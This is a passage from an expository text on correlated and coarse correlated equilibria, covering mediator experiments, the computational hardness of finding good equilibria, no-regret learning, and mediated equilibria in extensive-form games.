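The subjects in these experiments played for small stakes. Duffy and Feltovich's subjects earned about $15 each for a session of up to an hour, and those of Georgalos and colleagues earned about £10. Most were students who couldn't talk to one another and rarely met the same partner twice in a row. A longer relationship might build the missing trust, but there is little evidence of that so far. When Georgalos and colleagues kept 24 people in the same pairs for all 20 rounds, both members signed up 9% of the time, which was not significantly more than among strangers.

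Letting people talk might make a bigger difference, though it could also make the manager unnecessary. Duffy and Feltovich describe an earlier experiment by Moreno and Wooders on the three-player game in which two players win by matching faces with the third. The players could message one another before choosing. The two with shared interests coordinated closely without a manager, and the coalition-proof correlated equilibrium described the results better than the Nash equilibrium did.

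The experimenters also read the odds aloud and checked or explained them, so people had good reason to believe the lottery was what the manager claimed. A cartel's clients, or drivers facing an unfamiliar system, may be less sure. The lotteries were mostly coin flips or three-way draws, so the experiments did not test the bargaining rules or the neutral rules where they recommend other lotteries.

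It is hard to predict whether higher stakes would make drivers more or less likely to obey. A worse crash gives a driver told to yield more reason to obey, but it also makes daring more dangerous for a driver told to dare, because the other may not yield. At the crossing with traffic lights, where a crash costs each driver 99 and going alone is worth 1, a driver with a green light should go only if the other is at least 99% likely to stop. If drivers obeyed 75% of the time, which would be a good result in these experiments, both would be better off waiting.

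## Can the chosen distribution be computed or learned?

Finding the distribution that a rule selects is routine if the payoff table fits in a computer's memory. The greatest-total, highest-minimum and largest-margin rules are linear programs, the maximum-Gini rule is a quadratic program, and the Nash bargaining rule maximizes a concave function over the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

But the table grows very quickly with the number of players. Thirty drivers with two routes each have more than a billion joint actions. A list of the roads, the routes and the delay at each level of traffic is enough to describe the game, and a computer can work out any driver's payoff from it when needed. Computer scientists call games with such short descriptions succinct or compact.

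Finding some equilibrium of a compact game is still easy. Jiang and Leyton-Brown note that, for most kinds of compact description, there are efficient algorithms that return one CE, which is also a CCE. An algorithm is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the description. But the equilibrium it returns may not be the one the manager wants.

### Why it is hard to beat the worst equilibrium

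In 2008 Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed that finding the correlated equilibrium with the greatest total payoff is NP-hard in many compact games, including congestion games. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give efficient algorithms for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

Finding an equilibrium with 90%, or even 50%, of the best total is also hard in general. Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, proved that in compact games it is NP-hard to find a CCE whose total payoff is any higher than that of the worst CCE.

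The proof starts from a compact game with $n$ players in which it is NP-hard to tell whether any joint action has a total payoff of at least $W$. Equilibrium plays no part in this problem. Barman and Ligett then give every player one extra action, which we can call quitting, and change the payoffs as follows:

| Who quits | Payoff to each player who quits | Payoff to each player who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
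| Nobody | – | The old total, divided by $n$ |
| Exactly one player | $W/n$ | 0 |
| Two or more players | $e/n$ | 0 |

The number $e$ is less than $W$ but at least $W/n$. A player who quits always gets at least $e/n$, so every CCE must give each player at least that much. If everybody quits, each player gets exactly $e/n$, and nobody gains by being the only one to change their action. So "everybody quits" is the worst CCE, with a total of $e$.

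If some old joint action has a total of at least $W$, the manager can get a total above $e$ by recommending the old joint action with the highest total. It is a Nash equilibrium because each player gets an equal share of the total, so switching to another old action can't help, and quitting alone gives a player only $W/n$.

Now suppose instead that some CCE has a total above $e$. The total is at most $e$ whenever somebody quits, so in some draws nobody quits. In the draws where somebody does quit, no player would lose by always quitting. For the players to be willing to sign up, each must therefore average at least $W/n$ in the other draws. The old total then averages at least $W$ in those draws, so at least one old joint action reaches $W$. So an algorithm that could tell whether any CCE beats the worst one would also solve the original problem.

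The same game shows that the fairness rules are no easier to compute. "Everybody quits" also has the lowest minimum payoff of any CCE, so finding a CCE with a higher minimum is NP-hard. Even finding a CCE that is Pareto-efficient within the set is NP-hard, because an algorithm that returned one would give everybody $e/n$ only if no better equilibrium existed. A manager may therefore have to recommend a distribution that every player would like to replace.

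Allowing small violations of the equilibrium conditions doesn't help much. With payoffs between 0 and 1, Barman and Ligett let each player gain up to $1/(2n^3)$ by staying out, and it is still hard to find a distribution whose total payoff is $1+1/n$ times that of the worst CCE. Some best CCE is short enough to write down, but the manager has to find it. With 30 drivers and two routes each, one best CCE is a corner of the set of CCEs and uses at most 61 of the roughly one billion joint actions, but the manager doesn't know which actions those are.

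These results concern the hardest games of each kind. They rule out an efficient method that works for every compact game, but a manager usually faces one particular game, which may have structure that makes the problem easier.

### Games with a helpful structure

Jiang and Leyton-Brown found a condition under which the manager can still compute the best CCE. It replaces the equilibrium conditions with prices. For each player $i$ and each fixed action $k$, choose a price $y_{i,k}\ge 0$, and define the adjusted total of a joint action as

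$$\tilde w(a)=\sum_i u_i(a)+\sum_i\sum_k y_{i,k}\,\big[u_i(a)-u_i(k,a_{-i})\big].$$

The second part penalizes joint actions where players would do better by staying out and rewards those where they would do worse. Under any CCE, each bracket is at least zero on average, so the average adjusted total is at least as high as the average ordinary total. The highest adjusted total is therefore an upper bound on the average total in the best CCE, whatever the prices. The prices that minimize this bound make it equal to the best CCE's average total.

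In Chicken, the best prices are the shadow prices, which are $3/4$ on always daring for each driver and zero on always yielding. When only one driver dares, the ordinary total is 9. The driver who yields would lose 2 by daring, which adds $3/4 \times 2 = 1.5$, so the adjusted total is 10.5. When both yield, the ordinary total is 12, but each would gain 1 by daring, which subtracts $3/4 \times 2 = 1.5$, so the adjusted total is also 10.5. A crash has an adjusted total of 0. Every joint action except a crash therefore reaches the highest adjusted total, 10.5, which is also the total under the 5.25 lottery.

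With 30 drivers and two routes each, the manager would search over 60 prices instead of a billion probabilities. For each set of prices, the manager has to find the joint action with the highest adjusted total. If an efficient algorithm can do that, an efficient algorithm can also find the best CCE.

This works in polymatrix games on a tree. In a polymatrix game, each player chooses one action, uses it in a separate two-player game with each neighbour, and receives the sum of the payoffs. If the links form a tree, the manager can start with the outermost players, record the best adjusted total for each action of the player they are linked to, and work inwards. Jiang and Leyton-Brown used this method to compute the best CE.

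It also works when each driver picks a single road from the same list. Signing up in advance makes the calculation easier. A driver who stays out takes the coast road whatever the manager would have recommended, so the weight on that deviation is the same for every recommendation. Each road's contribution to the adjusted total then depends only on how many drivers use it, and the manager can consider the roads one at a time. For a CE, the weight depends on both the recommended road and the road the driver switches to, so the calculation links pairs of roads. Jiang and Leyton-Brown solved the problem for CCEs but left it open for CEs.

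Barman and Ligett add aggregative games, in which a player's payoff depends on their own action and a short summary of everybody's actions, such as an industry's total output. Their algorithm finds an approximate CE with a total close to the best, and it is easy to adapt to CCEs. It builds a list of joint actions one at a time. At each step it calculates how much each player would have gained from each possible switch, averaged over the list so far, and how far the average total falls short of the best possible. It then adds a joint action that counteracts the largest of these gains and shortfalls. Once the list is long enough, drawing from it at random gives each player almost no reason to disobey and achieves almost the highest total.

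The manager can use the same procedure to seek the highest minimum payoff by tracking how far each player's payoff falls short of that goal. So in these games, the choice between the greatest total and the highest minimum doesn't have to depend on which is easier to compute.

### Players who learn by themselves

Barman and Ligett's algorithm resembles repeated play in which players notice what they could have done better and adjust. Real players can do this without a manager, and if they adjust well enough, their average play approaches the set of CCEs.

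The reason is short. Suppose the players have played $T$ rounds, with joint action $a^t$ in round $t$. Player $i$'s regret about a fixed action $k$ is the average amount that $i$ would have gained by playing $k$ every time:

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_i(k,a^t_{-i})-u_i(a^t)\big]=\sum_a p(a)\,\big[u_i(k,a_{-i})-u_i(a)\big],$$

where $p(a)$ is the share of rounds in which the players chose $a$. The right side is what a player would gain by staying out of a lottery with probabilities $p$. If nobody's regret about any action exceeds $\varepsilon$, then $p$ is a CCE with tolerance $\varepsilon$.

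Many simple learning rules make regret vanish whatever the other players do. One is multiplicative weights, in which a player keeps a weight for each action and chooses each action with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, the player raises each weight by a factor that is larger the better that action would have done in that round. If everyone does this, the number of rounds needed to reach a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log n/\varepsilon^2$, where $n$ is the number of actions.

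But the argument doesn't show which CCE the players will approach, or even that their average play will settle on one. Any CCE with rational probabilities is the average play of some sequence of rounds that leaves no player with regret. In Chicken, the drivers could repeat a cycle of five rounds in which they crash in one, row alone dares in two, and column alone dares in two. Each driver would average 3.6, the lowest equal payoff in any CCE, and neither would have done better with a fixed action.

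When both drivers in Chicken use multiplicative weights with small steps, and each sees how well both actions would have done against the other's current odds, the outcome depends on their starting odds. If column yields with probability $y$, daring is better for row by $3y-2$. Two drivers who start with the same odds always make the same adjustments, and they settle on yielding two times in three, the mixed Nash equilibrium, which gives them 4.67 each. If row starts out even slightly more likely to dare, column has less reason to dare than row does, so the difference grows until row always dares and gets 7, while column always yields and gets 2.

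Neither result is the 5.25 lottery, although the drivers could produce it without a manager. In odd rounds, column could yield while row tosses a coin between daring and yielding, and in even rounds they could swap roles. Over time, each one-sided outcome would occur a quarter of the time and mutual yielding half the time. But the drivers would have to agree to take turns, and a driver who tries only to reduce their own regret has no reason to start. Row, for instance, would rather dare in every odd round, since column yields in those rounds.

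How much this matters depends on how bad the worst CCE is. In congestion games with linear delays, the bound of 2.5 times the minimum also applies to drivers who learn without regret, so their total delay will eventually be about that or lower. But the pricing algorithms that Nisan and Zerah studied could learn without regret and still charge arbitrarily high prices. If a regulator relies on learning in such a market, the details of the algorithms determine which equilibrium results.

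### How quickly learners can reach a good equilibrium

A cleverer learning rule might avoid regret and also reach a high total payoff. Anagnostides, Kalavasis and Sandholm (2024), in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning*, examined how many rounds this would take. They made the problem as easy as they could for the players. There are only two players, each with $n$ actions, and both know the whole payoff table and can coordinate their learning rules in advance.

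The result depends on which distributions a short history of play can produce. In each round, the players choose their actions independently, and each may randomize. After $T$ rounds, their average play is a mixture of $T$ distributions, each with independent actions. Anagnostides and colleagues call such a mixture $T$-sparse. The turn-taking scheme in Chicken is 2-sparse because it alternates between two kinds of round.

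With $T=1$, a CCE is a Nash equilibrium, and finding the one with the greatest total has long been known to be NP-hard. With $T=n$ there is no restriction, because any distribution is a mixture of $n$ product distributions, one for each of row's actions, and a linear program finds the best CCE efficiently. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the problem remains hard for $T$ almost up to $n$. For any constant $\delta>0$, it is NP-hard to find an $n^{1-\delta}$-sparse CCE with a total close to the best that such a mixture can achieve, even if the players may gain a little by staying out. The allowed shortfall in the total and the allowed gain both shrink as a power of $1/n$.

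The proof uses cliques, groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. In the game built from a network, each player names a point, and together they get 1 if the points are linked and slightly more if they name the same one. Each player can also bet on which point the other will name and win a large amount from them by guessing correctly. To avoid losing such bets, the players have to spread their choices over many points, and to keep the total high, those points must be linked. A good equilibrium therefore reveals a clique, and if the equilibrium consists of $T$ rounds, one of them reveals a clique at least $1/(2T)$ times as large as the largest in the network. Approximating the largest clique even roughly is NP-hard, so $T$ can't be much smaller than $n$.

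If P ≠ NP, no efficient learning rule can guarantee a nearly optimal CCE in substantially fewer than $n$ rounds in every two-player game. The same is true if the goal is the highest minimum payoff, the best payoff for one particular player, or any fixed fraction of the greatest total payoff, at least when every round counts equally.

The barrier is fairly low, because the theorem rules out nothing after about $n$ rounds, which is how long a player with $n$ actions needs to try each one once. Two players who know the table could solve the linear program and then play its solution one piece per round, with suitable weights on the rounds. Ordinary learning rules also take longer than $n$ rounds to reach the precision used in the proof. The proof's tolerance shrinks so quickly that the standard guarantee for multiplicative weights would need far more than $n$ rounds to meet it.

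Learners often accept less precision in return for speed. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the result to tolerances that shrink only as a power of $1/\log n$, but they need a stronger assumption, the planted clique conjecture that no efficient algorithm can find a small clique hidden in a random network. Under this assumption, no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal CCE made up of only a few rounds (a power of $\log n$).

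In a small game, the main obstacle is getting players to the chosen distribution, not the time it takes to learn. The drivers in Chicken could reach the 5.25 lottery in two rounds, but nothing in their learning rule would lead them there.

### Steering the learners

Some learning rules are designed to reach good equilibria. Barman and Ligett report that Marden, Young and Pao designed one in 2012 that eventually leads players to a Pareto-efficient CCE without a manager computing it. But that rule wasn't shown to do so in a reasonable time, and Barman and Ligett's theorem makes it unlikely that any such rule could in all compact games. Faster rules exist for particular kinds of game, such as those in which people share the cost of a network.

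A manager who can make payments could also steer players who follow ordinary learning rules. Suppose the manager in Chicken draws from the 4.8 lottery, in which each driver dares alone two times in five, and promises to pay 3 to any driver who obeys while the other disobeys. Obeying then earns a driver at least 1 more on average than disobeying, whatever the driver is told and however the other driver responds to their own recommendation. A driver whose regret vanishes must therefore disobey less and less often. Once both obey, the manager pays nothing, because the lottery is an equilibrium without the payments.

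These payments address the doubts about other players that led people to disobey in the experiments. But the manager needs money and has to see what both drivers do. The 5.25 lottery would cost more to maintain. A driver told to yield gains nothing by obeying, even when the other driver obeys, so the manager would have to keep paying a small reward for yielding. This is another reason to choose a lottery with some margin.

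If the players are computer programs, a designer can also build the selection rule into their training. Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026) do this in *Phi-Actor-Critic* for agents that learn by trial and error. They use the term "selection gap" for the problem that low regret keeps agents near the set of equilibria but doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. Their method uses swap regret, which measures what an agent would have gained by replacing one action with another every time it was played. If every agent's average swap regret goes to zero, average play approaches the set of CEs, not just the larger set of CCEs.

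During training, a neural network called the critic sees the whole game and estimates each agent's long-run payoff and its regret about every alternative action. The agents' own networks, the actors, then adjust their behaviour to solve

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i Q_i\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad M_i\le 0.15\ \text{ for every agent } i,$$

where $\pi$ is the agents' joint behaviour, $Q_i$ is agent $i$'s estimated long-run payoff and $M_i$ is the estimated size of its regret. Each agent's regret has a price that rises while it is above the limit, much like the prices in Jiang and Leyton-Brown's method. The price stays at zero early in training so that agents explore first, since they can't estimate their regret about actions they have never tried. After training, each agent acts on what it observes, and nobody sends recommendations.

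Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small repeated games. In Chicken, other methods often drifted towards one driver always giving way, while theirs produced more balanced play. It also led agents to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and to hunt the stag together in a game where hunters can otherwise settle for hares alone.

The last result is not an equilibrium of the one-shot game. With these payoffs, an agent gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator, far above the limit of 0.15. Cooperation can satisfy the limit only if the critic predicts that defecting will lower the agent's payoffs in later rounds. So the method isn't choosing among the CEs of the payoff table here, and a manager who needs a single-round equilibrium can't rely on it.

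They also tried it in Harvest, a simulated orchard in which apples grow back more slowly if agents pick too many. The averages over five runs were:

| Method | Total apples collected | Inequality (Gini coefficient) | Total × (1 − inequality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-Actor-Critic | 134.3 | 0.26 | 99.4 |
| MAPPO | 116.6 | 0.18 | 95.5 |
| QMIX | 94.5 | 0.40 | 59.3 |

MAPPO and QMIX are standard methods for training several agents together. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the agents share the apples, and is different from the Gini impurity that the neutral rule maximizes. The new method collected the most apples, but MAPPO divided its apples more equally, and their combined scores differ by less than the variation between MAPPO's runs. Which did better depends on how much a manager cares about equality.

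It is also unclear how much the regret limit contributes. In a pursuit game, removing it lowered the average reward from 12.6 to 10.9, but the standard deviation between runs was about 7. Total regret rose only from 482 to 510. Removing instead the component that makes agents try actions they regret not having played raised total regret to 1,933. The experiments suggest that agents can learn to get high total payoffs with fairly low estimated regret, but they don't show that the agents found the best equilibrium, or even an exact equilibrium.

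### Games with several moves

In a game with several moves, the manager also has to decide when players commit. Farina, Bianchi and Sandholm (2019), in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games*, compare three arrangements. Extensive-form games are games played on a tree, in which players may move in turn and may not know everything that has happened. In each arrangement, the manager draws a complete plan for every player at the start:

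- **Commit once:** players sign up before the game starts, without seeing any of their plan.
- **Commit at each move:** players decide at each of their turns whether to accept the next recommended move, before seeing it.
- **Decide after seeing each move:** players see each recommended move and then choose whether to follow it.

Under the last two arrangements, a player who refuses or disobeys gets no further recommendations.

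Playing the three-by-three game from the 1978 literature twice shows the difference. Suppose a single coin toss decides whether the players choose middle-centre in both rounds or bottom-right in both. Each player expects 9 in total. A player who stays out gets at most 3.5 in the first round, but can then see how the coin fell and respond in the second, earning another 5.5 on average, for a total of at most 9. Players who commit once are therefore just willing to sign up.

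The plan fails if players commit at each move. After the first round, both know the result of the toss, so the player about to get 2 again would rather leave and get 4. The manager can fix this by tossing again before the second round. But if players see each move before deciding, no toss will work in the second round, because top-left is then the only equilibrium. The total in that round falls from 9 to 6.

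In general, the later players can back out, the fewer distributions the manager can use. Farina and colleagues prove that any equilibrium when players decide after seeing each move is also an equilibrium when they commit at each move, and that any equilibrium of this second kind is also an equilibrium when they commit only once. Giving players more freedom to back out therefore cannot raise the best total.

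They measured the differences in Sheriff, the smuggling game, and in a version of Battleship, in which two fleets take turns shooting at each other. These are the results for one large version of each:

| Arrangement | Sheriff: best total | Sheriff: time to compute | Battleship: best total | Battleship: time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit once | 28.57 | 13 minutes | 0 | 26 minutes |
| Commit at each move | 25 | 1 hour 34 minutes | −1.96 | 1 hour 3 minutes |
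| Decide after seeing each move | 25 | 6 hours 26 minutes | −1.96 | 2 hours 57 minutes |

Committing once gave the best total and was the quickest to compute, because it requires the fewest conditions. Letting players see each move before deciding usually didn't lower the best total compared with having them decide just before seeing it, though in the smallest version of Sheriff the total fell from 9.57 to 9.08. In a third game, in which players bid for cards, all three arrangements had the same best total. A manager therefore can't assume that early commitment is worth asking for, especially since people in the experiments were reluctant to sign up.

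These computations are efficient with two players and no chance events, such as dice rolls or a shuffled deck. With a third player or chance events, finding the best total is NP-hard under all three arrangements, even if the whole game tree fits in memory. Barman and Ligett found a different difficulty, which arises because the full table is too large to write out.

Zhang and Sandholm, in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, trace this difficulty to what the manager can remember. In all three arrangements, the manager can't use what one player has learned during the game when making a recommendation to another, which they show is equivalent to the manager repeatedly forgetting. A forgetful manager has to coordinate in advance what to do in situations it won't later be able to tell apart, and there may be too many combinations to search.

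Zhang and Sandholm instead let players report what they have seen, and the manager remembers these reports and can use them in later recommendations to any player. Players may lie or say nothing, so the manager has to choose a strategy under which each player does best by being honest and obedient, as long as the others are too. Zhang and Sandholm turn this into a larger game in which the manager is an extra player. This game only has to cover cases in which at most one player deviates, so it stays small enough to solve efficiently. The manager can then compute the best equilibrium for any goal, even with three or more players and chance events.

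The calculation is fastest when players can stay silent but can't lie, for example because they have to show documents. The manager then solves a linear program only slightly larger than the game tree. Zhang and Sandholm argue that many proposed applications of correlated equilibria, such as ride-sharing companies and online marketplaces, involve a manager who can listen and remember, so a model that includes such a manager suits them better.

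This approach does require more of the players. In Sheriff, the smuggler would have to decide what to tell a manager who also advises the sheriff. "Efficient" here is also relative to the size of the game tree. If 30 drivers each choose between two routes at once, the tree has more than a billion endpoints, so even a manager with a perfect memory needs a road network whose structure makes the computation easier.
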